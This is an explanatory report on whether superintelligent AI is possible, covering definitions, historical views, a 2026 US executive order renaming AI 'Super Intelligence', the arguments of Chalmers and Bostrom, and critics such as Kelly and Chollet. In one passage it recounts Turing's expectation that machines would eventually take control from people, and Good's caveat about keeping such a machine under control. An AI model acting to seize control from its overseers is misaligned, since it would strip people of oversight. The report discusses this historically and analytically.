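# Whether superintelligent AI is possible, and why public figures hesitate to say so

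## What superintelligence means and what it would be for it to be possible

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain. The word now almost always refers to a machine, which some writers make explicit by saying artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Nobody has built one. Some researchers think that people can and soon will. Others expect it only in the distant future, or expect something much weaker than the name suggests. Still others think that the idea is incoherent or that such a machine cannot exist. Politicians, scientists and heads of companies were slow to discuss superintelligence publicly as a real possibility. This report also covers their reluctance, because outsiders often have little to go on except what prominent people are willing to say.

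An early definition, still in use, comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1966), an essay that many bibliographies date to 1965, described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most people now cite the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

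Good's definition is slightly stricter than Bostrom's, because it requires a machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, not "virtually all". A machine that outdid every scientist, general and novelist but wrote worse limericks than people do would meet Bostrom's definition and fail Good's. Good's argument depends on the machine being better than people at designing machines. Since that is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than they can. Good also sets the standard at the cleverest person, where Bostrom writes only "humans". The usual reading follows Good here, so a superintelligence would have to beat the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation, which no human comes close to doing.

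Both definitions concern what the machine can do. Neither requires it to be conscious, have feelings or think like a human, so showing that computers cannot be conscious would not show that they cannot be superintelligent. Both definitions are also vague. Neither puts a number on "far" or "greatly", so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

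A superintelligence would have to be much better than people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is AI that performs about as well as people across most or all intellectual tasks. Superhuman skill at a single task is not superintelligence either. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but they cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment.

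AI may not advance in orderly stages from single-task systems to AGI and then superintelligence, although popular accounts tend to present it that way, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* does. A system can be far better than people at some tasks while it remains worse at others, and by the time it catches up on its weakest task, it may be far ahead on the rest. In that case, there may never be a period in which machines are roughly as good as people at everything.

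### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kind of life evolving much faster than animals, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines for fear of being supplanted by them.

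Butler was at least half satirical. Turing was more serious, though he knew the idea would sound heretical. He presented it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. The programme came from Manchester, and its regular panellists, who included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, discussed each guest's talk. Turing began by remarking that people usually accept without question that you cannot make a machine think for you, and the heresy in his title was to question this.

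Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, a timeline of early ideas about AI). Machines would not die, he reasoned, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also expected opposition from intellectuals, who would be afraid of losing their jobs.

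Muehlhauser traces Good's mechanism for reaching superintelligence to a 1959 piece, in which Good wrote that an "explosion" would occur once a sufficiently good machine was put to work designing an even better one. In the later essay, Good called this the "intelligence explosion". Whether AI that improves AI would speed up in this way is a separate and much-disputed question. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and suggested that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

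Two of the earliest people to argue seriously that superintelligence is possible both remarked on how odd it was to do so, but we should not conclude too much from this. Turing may have chosen his title partly for fun, and neither man could know what his colleagues privately thought. Perhaps other mathematicians agreed and kept quiet, thought the idea silly, or, for the most part, had never considered it. An outsider could not have told which of these was true.

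The next important figure was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist. In 1993 he presented an essay on what he called the technological singularity at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the singularity to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Bostrom's 2014 book was more academic. It mostly dropped the talk of a singularity and compared several routes to superintelligence, including biological ones, and researchers and officials have used its vocabulary since.

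### Possible in principle, feasible, near

When people disagree about whether superintelligence is a "credible possibility", they are often not disagreeing about the same thing. The phrase covers three claims.

Superintelligence is possible in principle if no law of physics, logic or computation rules it out. This is a weak claim. A crewed voyage to another star is possible in principle, since nothing in physics forbids a ship that takes several centuries to arrive, but nobody can build one now.

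Superintelligence is feasible if people could build it with methods and resources they can plausibly obtain. Feasibility therefore depends on chips, electricity, data, money and ideas, not only on the laws of nature. Someone might accept that a superintelligent machine could exist and still hold that human engineers will never work out how to build one, or that building it would take more resources than any civilisation could supply.

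Superintelligence is near if its chance of arriving within one or two decades is high enough to matter for decisions now. Something can be feasible without being near, such as a railway tunnel under the Bering Strait, which engineers could probably dig but which transport ministries don't plan train services around. Nearness depends on what people choose to do as well as what they can do, so a war, a loss of investment or an agreement to stop could each make superintelligence less near without making it less feasible.

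This last claim can be true even if superintelligence probably won't arrive. Suppose a minister puts the chance of superintelligence within fifteen years at one in ten. She expects it not to happen in that time, but governments spend heavily on preparing for disasters that are no more likely. If she thinks the stakes are high enough, a one in ten chance is enough to affect what she does this year, and so for her superintelligence is near. A colleague who tells her that it probably won't come in the next fifteen years agrees with her. To disagree, he would have to make the much bolder claim that the chance is small enough to ignore.

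A speaker can affirm that superintelligence is possible in principle and deny that it is near in a single breath:

"A machine far cleverer than any of us wouldn't break any law of physics, but there is no realistic chance that anyone in this room will live to see one."

The sentence does not address feasibility. This speaker would honestly say that superintelligence is possible but not a serious prospect. A journalist who heard only one part of that answer could fairly report the speaker as a believer or as a sceptic. The popular dismissal "that's science fiction" is ambiguous in a similar way. It might mean that such machines cannot exist, that nobody knows how to make one, or that they are too far off to worry about, and listeners will usually hear whichever of these they already believe.

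Missed predictions about when superintelligence would arrive have no bearing on whether it is possible in principle. Good considered it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence in his sense, although he had said he would not be surprised if it took until 2030. Critics often cite such misses, and they are right to do so when the dispute is about dates, because people who expected superintelligence soon have been wrong before. Repeated misses might also be a modest reason to think that the engineering is harder than enthusiasts suppose.

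The reverse mistake, treating an argument that superintelligence is possible as an argument about when it will arrive, is just as common. Even a convincing argument that physics permits minds far better than human ones would leave open whether anyone will build one this century. An advocate who has shown only that such minds are possible still has most of the work to do before saying when one will be built.

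### Why the word is now ambiguous

For years, mainly philosophers, futurists and a fairly small number of AI researchers used the word "superintelligence". Then companies adopted it for something they intend to build. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the company announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, in a sense close to Bostrom's. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", by which he meant something like an assistant that knows its user deeply and helps them reach their personal goals. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote of a "humanist superintelligence" that would tend towards particular domains, such as medicine, and work within limits.

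These aims differ. A machine that beat every doctor at diagnosis and did nothing else would be enormously valuable, but by Bostrom's definition it would be more like a chess program than a superintelligence. A company's choice of name is weak evidence that superintelligence is feasible. Firms name their laboratories partly to attract investors and staff, a motive they would have whether or not their engineers knew how to build a superintelligence.

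The United States government gave the term another meaning on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all artificial intelligence. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies need not change earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

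The President had used the name a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He argued there that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Before the order appeared, Croxton (2026) had already explained to readers of *Defense One*, in *'Super Intelligence'*, how the President's label differs from the phrase's original meaning. The motive seems to have been largely public relations. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on the technology and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

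The order defines its new term in Section 3. For now, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that existing law (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)) already counts as artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's summary, that law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. On a plain reading, this definition is so broad that it includes software that suggests what film to watch next.

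This fits poorly with the reasons the order gives for the change. Its opening section describes "frontier systems", the most advanced models, as doing much more than imitating or automating separate parts of human intelligence, but the definition applies the name to everything, frontier or not. The drafters seem to have noticed the mismatch, because the order also directs the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology to propose, within 60 days, legislative language for a federal definition that reflects the capabilities in the opening section. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Even a definition that followed the opening section closely would still differ from Bostrom's, because that section does not require performance beyond that of the best human experts.

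The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. It is unclear whether the President received the proposal, and press coverage up to 4 December reported neither a delivery nor a delay. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public, so a draft may exist that no one outside the government has seen. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the broad definition stands until it does so or the President issues a further order.

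The order has little direct legal effect. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, it changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. It may have more effect on language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards, has posted a notice that it is updating its communications to use the new term. On the day of the order, the President and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Its voluntary commitments concern controls and audits for models that companies are already training and deploying.

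President Trump announced in a social media post that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking process, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Some executives already use the term. At a recent White House event, Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI".

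This makes American public statements from late September 2026 onwards unreliable evidence of what anyone believes. One check is to replace "Super Intelligence" with "AI" and see what the statement still claims about capability. "America will lead the world in Super Intelligence" means the same after the change, so it doesn't commit the speaker to any view about machines that outthink the best human minds. "Super Intelligence could be smarter than all of us combined within ten years" does commit the speaker, because it would still make a dated claim about capability if it said "AI".

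## The case that machines can far exceed human intelligence

The human brain, about 1.5 kilograms of tissue, shows that ordinary matter can be arranged to do physics, write novels and plan wars. People who believe superintelligence is possible see no good reason to think the brain is the best possible arrangement.

The best-known version of this argument appeared in 2014, when the film *Transcendence* prompted the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to write "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence" for *The Independent*. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than those in human brains. Tegmark explained the thinking behind this to *The Guardian*, in a remark that MIT News reproduces. As a physicist, he regards intelligence as a kind of information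 processing carried out by moving particles.

The argument combines two claims that need different support. The first is that a machine could do whatever a brain does. This draws on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows simple rules and never runs out of memory) can compute anything a physical system can. Fox (2024) sets out the reasoning in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. So if the brain is a physical system, an ordinary computer could reproduce what it does.

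Nobody can prove the thesis. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, call a version of it widely accepted but not undisputed, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the whole line of argument. The thesis also allows a simulation to take "exponentially longer", so a simulation could satisfy it and still be useless because it took longer than the age of the universe to finish one thought.

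The other claim is that intelligence above the human level is possible. The brain's existence doesn't show this, but the way brains evolved supports it. Evolution favoured brains that kept their owners alive long enough to have children. Those brains also had to be made of living cells, supplied with energy, kept cool and small enough to fit through a birth canal. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if this process had recently arrived at or near the upper limit of intelligence.

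That is an argument from improbability, but it is a good one. Anyone who rejects it has to believe that the limit on all possible thinkers is close to the human level. Machines do face limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but nobody has shown that these would stop them near that level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, at least if one counts the intelligence of groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Google DeepMind's earlier safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise assumes that there is no "human ceiling", partly because AI has already surpassed human ability on some clearly defined tasks.

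### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned these ideas into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He suggests that an AI++ should be at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, which asks for more than Bostrom's definition does. In outline, the argument runs:

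1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. The dates are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still deny that superintelligence is near. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

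A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban and a general loss of interest. Even with this exception, the argument can be refuted. If progress stopped because nobody was capable of the next step, that would not be a defeater, and a premise would be false. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to go on. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

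Chalmers offers several ways to support the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, and that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would count as AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. People might also create AI by starting with a simple system and a learning algorithm and exposing it to the right environment. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the whole program by hand, and he judged well, since today's leading AI companies train their systems on enormous amounts of data.

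The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation may not be extendible either, because once a simulation matches a brain, making it more accurate gives you the same brain. Learning looks much more extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm, supply more data or train for longer.

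A system that only imitated people might stop improving around their level, which matters more now than it did in 2010 because current systems learn largely from text that people have written. Genewein and colleagues think that getting from AGI to superintelligence will probably require going beyond data that humans have produced. They point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of those games settle who won, but no such rules settle whether a new theory of inflation is right or a proposed drug works. Genewein and colleagues count the lack of good enough feedback among the most plausible practical barriers to AI improving itself. So learning is an extendible method where something can reliably check the answers, but it is less clear how far it extends elsewhere.

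The third premise is a more careful version of Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the structure of his argument.

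Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise by 10%. This version requires machines to have two abilities. The first, such as programming, can be used to improve itself. The second, such as scientific reasoning, is one that people care about, and it improves as the first does. Chalmers concedes that the second might not follow the first. A machine that gets steadily better at writing programs might not get better at making peace, although it might get better at writing programs that can make peace.

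Someone who rejects the third premise can still expect superintelligence. Human engineers could keep extending the method they used to build AI+, without handing the design work to machines. Whether they succeeded would depend only on how far that method can be extended.

### Bostrom's three forms and the hardware behind them

Chalmers says little about how a superintelligence would differ from a clever person, but Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms it could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which would do what a human mind does, but much faster. The study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote his example of an emulated brain that runs at ten thousand times normal speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That estimate is about right, since four hours at that speed would allow more than four years of thinking.

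A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system. Large companies weakly resemble one, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

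The three forms of superintelligence suit different jobs. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group does better when its members can work on separate parts of a task. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things.

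He bases his view that machines could take these forms on a comparison of brains and computers, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and optical links between processors carry them at close to the speed of light.

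Signal speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as one unit. If a signal must cross the brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain made of nerve fibres can be at most 60 centimetres across. An electronic system that met the same condition could be the size of a dwarf planet. Human brains are well below the biological limit because they also have to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can get from food. Size alone does not determine intelligence, though, since the sperm whale has a brain about five times as large as a human's.

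The ratio of ten million compares how fast transistors switch with how fast neurons fire, which is different from how fast machines and people think. A neuron does more when it fires than a transistor does when it switches, and the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to allow for this by supposing that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. That would still leave a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the computing that decides whether a neuron fires, and the supplement acknowledges that scientists do not agree on how much that takes. It is a reasonable argument that fast thinking is physically possible, but it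 does not show how to write a program that thinks.

Bostrom also lists advantages of being software. People can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas a human child starts with none of its parents' knowledge. They can alter a program, see what happens and undo the change. Copies with the same goal avoid much of the conflict that slows human organisations. They could also pool their memories, so that each of a billion copies knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour.

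Some of these advantages matter more than others for today's AI systems. These systems are not simulated brains, so the comparison with neurons reveals little about them directly. Producing a single word takes a vast number of operations, so a fast chip does not guarantee fast thought. Their speed is clearest in reading, since according to Genewein and colleagues they can take in several books in seconds. They also benefit from not having to fit inside a skull, because companies spread one system across as many chips as they can afford to buy, power and connect.

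Machines' most important advantage is probably that they can be copied. Training a system is expensive, but a company can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Companies already use this to work on hard problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes a mathematical feat that reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

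Shared learning exists only in part. During training, copies can combine what they learn by averaging the adjustments each would make to the system's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. After training, the company usually freezes these parameters. If one copy then works out a new technique, the others will not know it unless that copy leaves them notes or the company trains the system again. Bostrom's hourly pooling of memories remains a prediction.

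### A million researcher-years a year

Copying and speed could greatly increase how much research AI can do, even if the quality of its thinking didn't improve. Suppose that a company builds an AI system that does research exactly as well as one good human researcher, then runs 100,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one year, the copies would do as much work as a million such researchers.

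This would meet at least part of a demanding standard for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so at least ten times faster. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 researcher-years over that decade. Counting only hours of work, the company's copies would match that in six months, which is more than ten times faster.

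However, this example measures only hours of work. It shows that machines could have more ideas of the sort people already have, but not that any of those ideas would be better. If a problem needs an insight that no researcher of this ability would reach in a lifetime, a million such researchers might not reach it either.

The copies would also be far more alike than human colleagues are, so when one overlooks a flaw in a proof, the next may well overlook it for the same reason. Human groups gain a good deal from combining people who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much a group of near-identical AI systems can gain in the same way. The company could give its copies different instructions, reading and specialities. That would probably help, but nobody knows whether it would produce the range of views in a real scientific field.

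Some research depends on physical processes that faster thinking cannot speed up. In a two-year project, researchers might spend one year thinking and one year waiting for cells to grow. If they thought ten times faster, the thinking would take about five weeks, but the cells would still take a year, so the project would finish less than twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinkers could only halve the time. Pure mathematics involves much less waiting than drug trials, so the same million researcher-years would transform some fields long before others. Clever researchers might find experiments that need less waiting, or simulate some of them, but they could not do this for everything.

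### From more thinking to better thinking

The step from "faster and more numerous" to "qualitatively beyond us" is one of the two weakest in the argument. Chalmers does not take it, since he stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which millions or billions of human-level systems each run orders of magnitude faster than they do now. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even though no single system would be above the human level.

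Part of this disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. If it means performing far better than the best people, a large enough group of fast thinkers would be superintelligent at any task where more work reliably gives better results. Searching for flaws in software may be such a task. Writing a great novel is much less obviously one, and the definition requires superiority in virtually every domain.

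Speed only helps a thinker who already has a good method or can find one. Given the right instructions, a patient clerk with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation that a computer can. The clerk could therefore produce everything a quality superintelligence would produce, without understanding any of it, but someone would have to supply those instructions. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess programs. More computing power for brute-force search does not get them far, and the breakthroughs came from better ways of deciding which moves to examine.

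Bostrom thinks higher-quality intelligence is possible mainly because of the gap between humans and other apes. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' and wired somewhat differently, yet only humans have built telescopes. If such a modest change made so much difference, the far larger changes available to engineers might make more. The comparison is suggestive, but it mixes two causes, because people also inherit language, books and tools. Genewein and colleagues think that this accumulated culture did much more than genetic change to raise human abilities in recent history. They remark that Einstein could not have discovered general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. To the extent that culture explains the gap, the gap is evidence of what large groups with good memories can do, and weaker evidence that a better brain would make a new kind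 of thought possible.

The optimist's best reply is that the company in the example could set its copies to work on improving AI. To start, they would need only enough ordinary progress, without any superhuman insight, to build a slightly better researcher that could replace them. Further progress would depend on whether the gains compound. Until that is known, the example shows that the workforce could be extraordinarily large but leaves the quality of its best ideas uncertain.

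### From possible to feasible

The other weak step is from "no law forbids it" to "people could build it". Only Chalmers's evolutionary argument, not the physical one, addresses this step, by pointing out that a blind process has already produced human-level intelligence. But that process had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet to work with, and it may also have been very lucky. Any species able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. And since evolution has not produced anything far above the human level, its record supports only the first of the three premises.

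Theory can describe an ideal agent, but it doesn't show how to build one. Marcus Hutter, who worked on the Google DeepMind report, devised a mathematical description of such an agent, called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No agent can do better on average across all computable tasks, when simpler tasks count for more. AIXI gives a precise meaning to the top of the intelligence scale, but no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving steadily.

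The better evidence for feasibility comes from engineering. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold. A decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply it by ten billion.

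Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for a decade. Growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply it roughly 9,500 times over ten years, so even a starting bill of $100 billion a year would end up several times larger than the world economy. Genewein and colleagues recognise that readers may doubt the spending projection, and they also give an estimate that excludes it. They expect better hardware and algorithms alone to cut the cost of running a given AI system by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This estimate also extends a trend, but it depends on much weaker assumptions. If someone built one human-level researcher, even at a ruinous price, running 100,000 of them would probably become affordable within a few years.

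Falling costs do not produce the first one, though. In 2010 Chalmers thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. The field has advanced a great deal since, but Genewein and colleagues still report fairly broad agreement that the current approach needs additions before it reaches human-level AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to extending the approach to superintelligence, but describe their arguments for this as neither complete nor conclusive.

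## The case that superintelligence is impossible or ill-defined

Some critics reject a premise of the arguments for superintelligence, that a machine could be "far better than the best human minds". A few think the phrase has no clear meaning, because intelligence does not come in amounts. Others accept that the phrase is meaningful but argue that logic, the nature of the brain or even the fact that we are human counts against such a machine ever existing. If these critics are right, cheaper computing will make little difference.

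### Intelligence is not a single quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote one of the best-known attacks on the concept. Kelly (2017) objects to drawing intelligence as a line, with small animals at one end, geniuses further along and empty space beyond them. He compares this to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so in that sense a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He adds that no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

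The conclusion does not follow, as Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* points out with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because they are far ahead in all of those skills, so the comparison doesn't require combining the skills into a single score. The comparison becomes unclear only when each player is ahead at something, and Bostrom's definition mostly avoids that problem by requiring superiority in virtually all domains.

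A reader of the post objected that nobody has a list of the skills that make up intelligence, as everyone does for playing centre field. This makes intelligence itself hard to measure, but it matters less for Bostrom's definition, which concerns domains such as proving theorems and designing drugs. People can compare results in those domains without agreeing on what intelligence consists of.

Kelly's better argument is about trade-offs. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a device that does many things, like a Swiss Army knife, does none of them very well. Machines as a class have long been able to outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but two centuries after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly likewise expects artificial minds to exceed us in many ways, but he doesn't expect any one of them to be better than us at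 everything we do.

However, a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, not the best specialised machines, and it could use far more energy and material than a brain does. A smartphone is a compromise between dozens of functions, but it takes better photographs than the dedicated digital cameras of the mid-1990s because its components are better. A superintelligence could also be a collection of specialised systems, with each problem sent to the right one. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is still some evidence that broad superiority is hard to engineer, although there has been little demand for a single machine that swims, climbs trees and threads needles.

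Kelly also argues that intelligence cannot be infinite, since no other physical quantity is, and asks how anyone knows that humans are not already at the maximum. But the limit could be far above human intelligence, and Chalmers's argument from evolution gives a reason to doubt that humans are near it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Kelly expects people to build machines that solve problems we cannot, but he would call them alien rather than superhuman. However good a squirrel's memory is, people still decide whether to cut down the woods where it lives. A machine that was worse than us at a few things could have a similar advantage over us, whatever we called it.

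### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, took a related position in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He began with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that he summarised as showing that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems. Human intelligence, he argued, is specialised for being human, and he doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

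Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He uses coin flips to explain what is wrong with applying the theorem this way. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row reveals nothing about the next flip, and no method of prediction can do better than guessing. But in our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is almost certainly biased.

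Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for predicting the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the chance that the next flip will be heads is estimated as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is one half before any flips, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The formula is more general than a fixed rule of always answering 73%, because it can learn any bias. It is less general than a person, who would notice if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction behind AIXI, is more general still, though no computer can run it. So some methods are more general than others, even though none works in every conceivable universe. They only have to work in universes that contain patterns, as ours does.

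Chollet gave other evidence that a mind cannot achieve much without the right surroundings. He wrote that children who grow up without human contact never acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Improving a brain without changing its environment would therefore do little, much as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt would not by itself raise output.

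Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of playing against itself to surpass everything people had learned about Go. He also thinks the differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because human brains are so alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

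Go is an easy case, though, because a computer can play millions of games quickly, while experiments on living things take time. Chollet's argument is therefore a good one against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent within days by thinking in isolation. It is much weaker against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by learning from the world over many years, or from millions of conversations and experiments at once.

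In his essay, Chollet predicts that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, through the work of countless people over a long time. He denies only that this AI would then rapidly improve itself, so anyone who cites the essay as proof that machines cannot surpass people has misread it.

### Gödel's theorem and the limits of programs

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier to argue that no machine could match the human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

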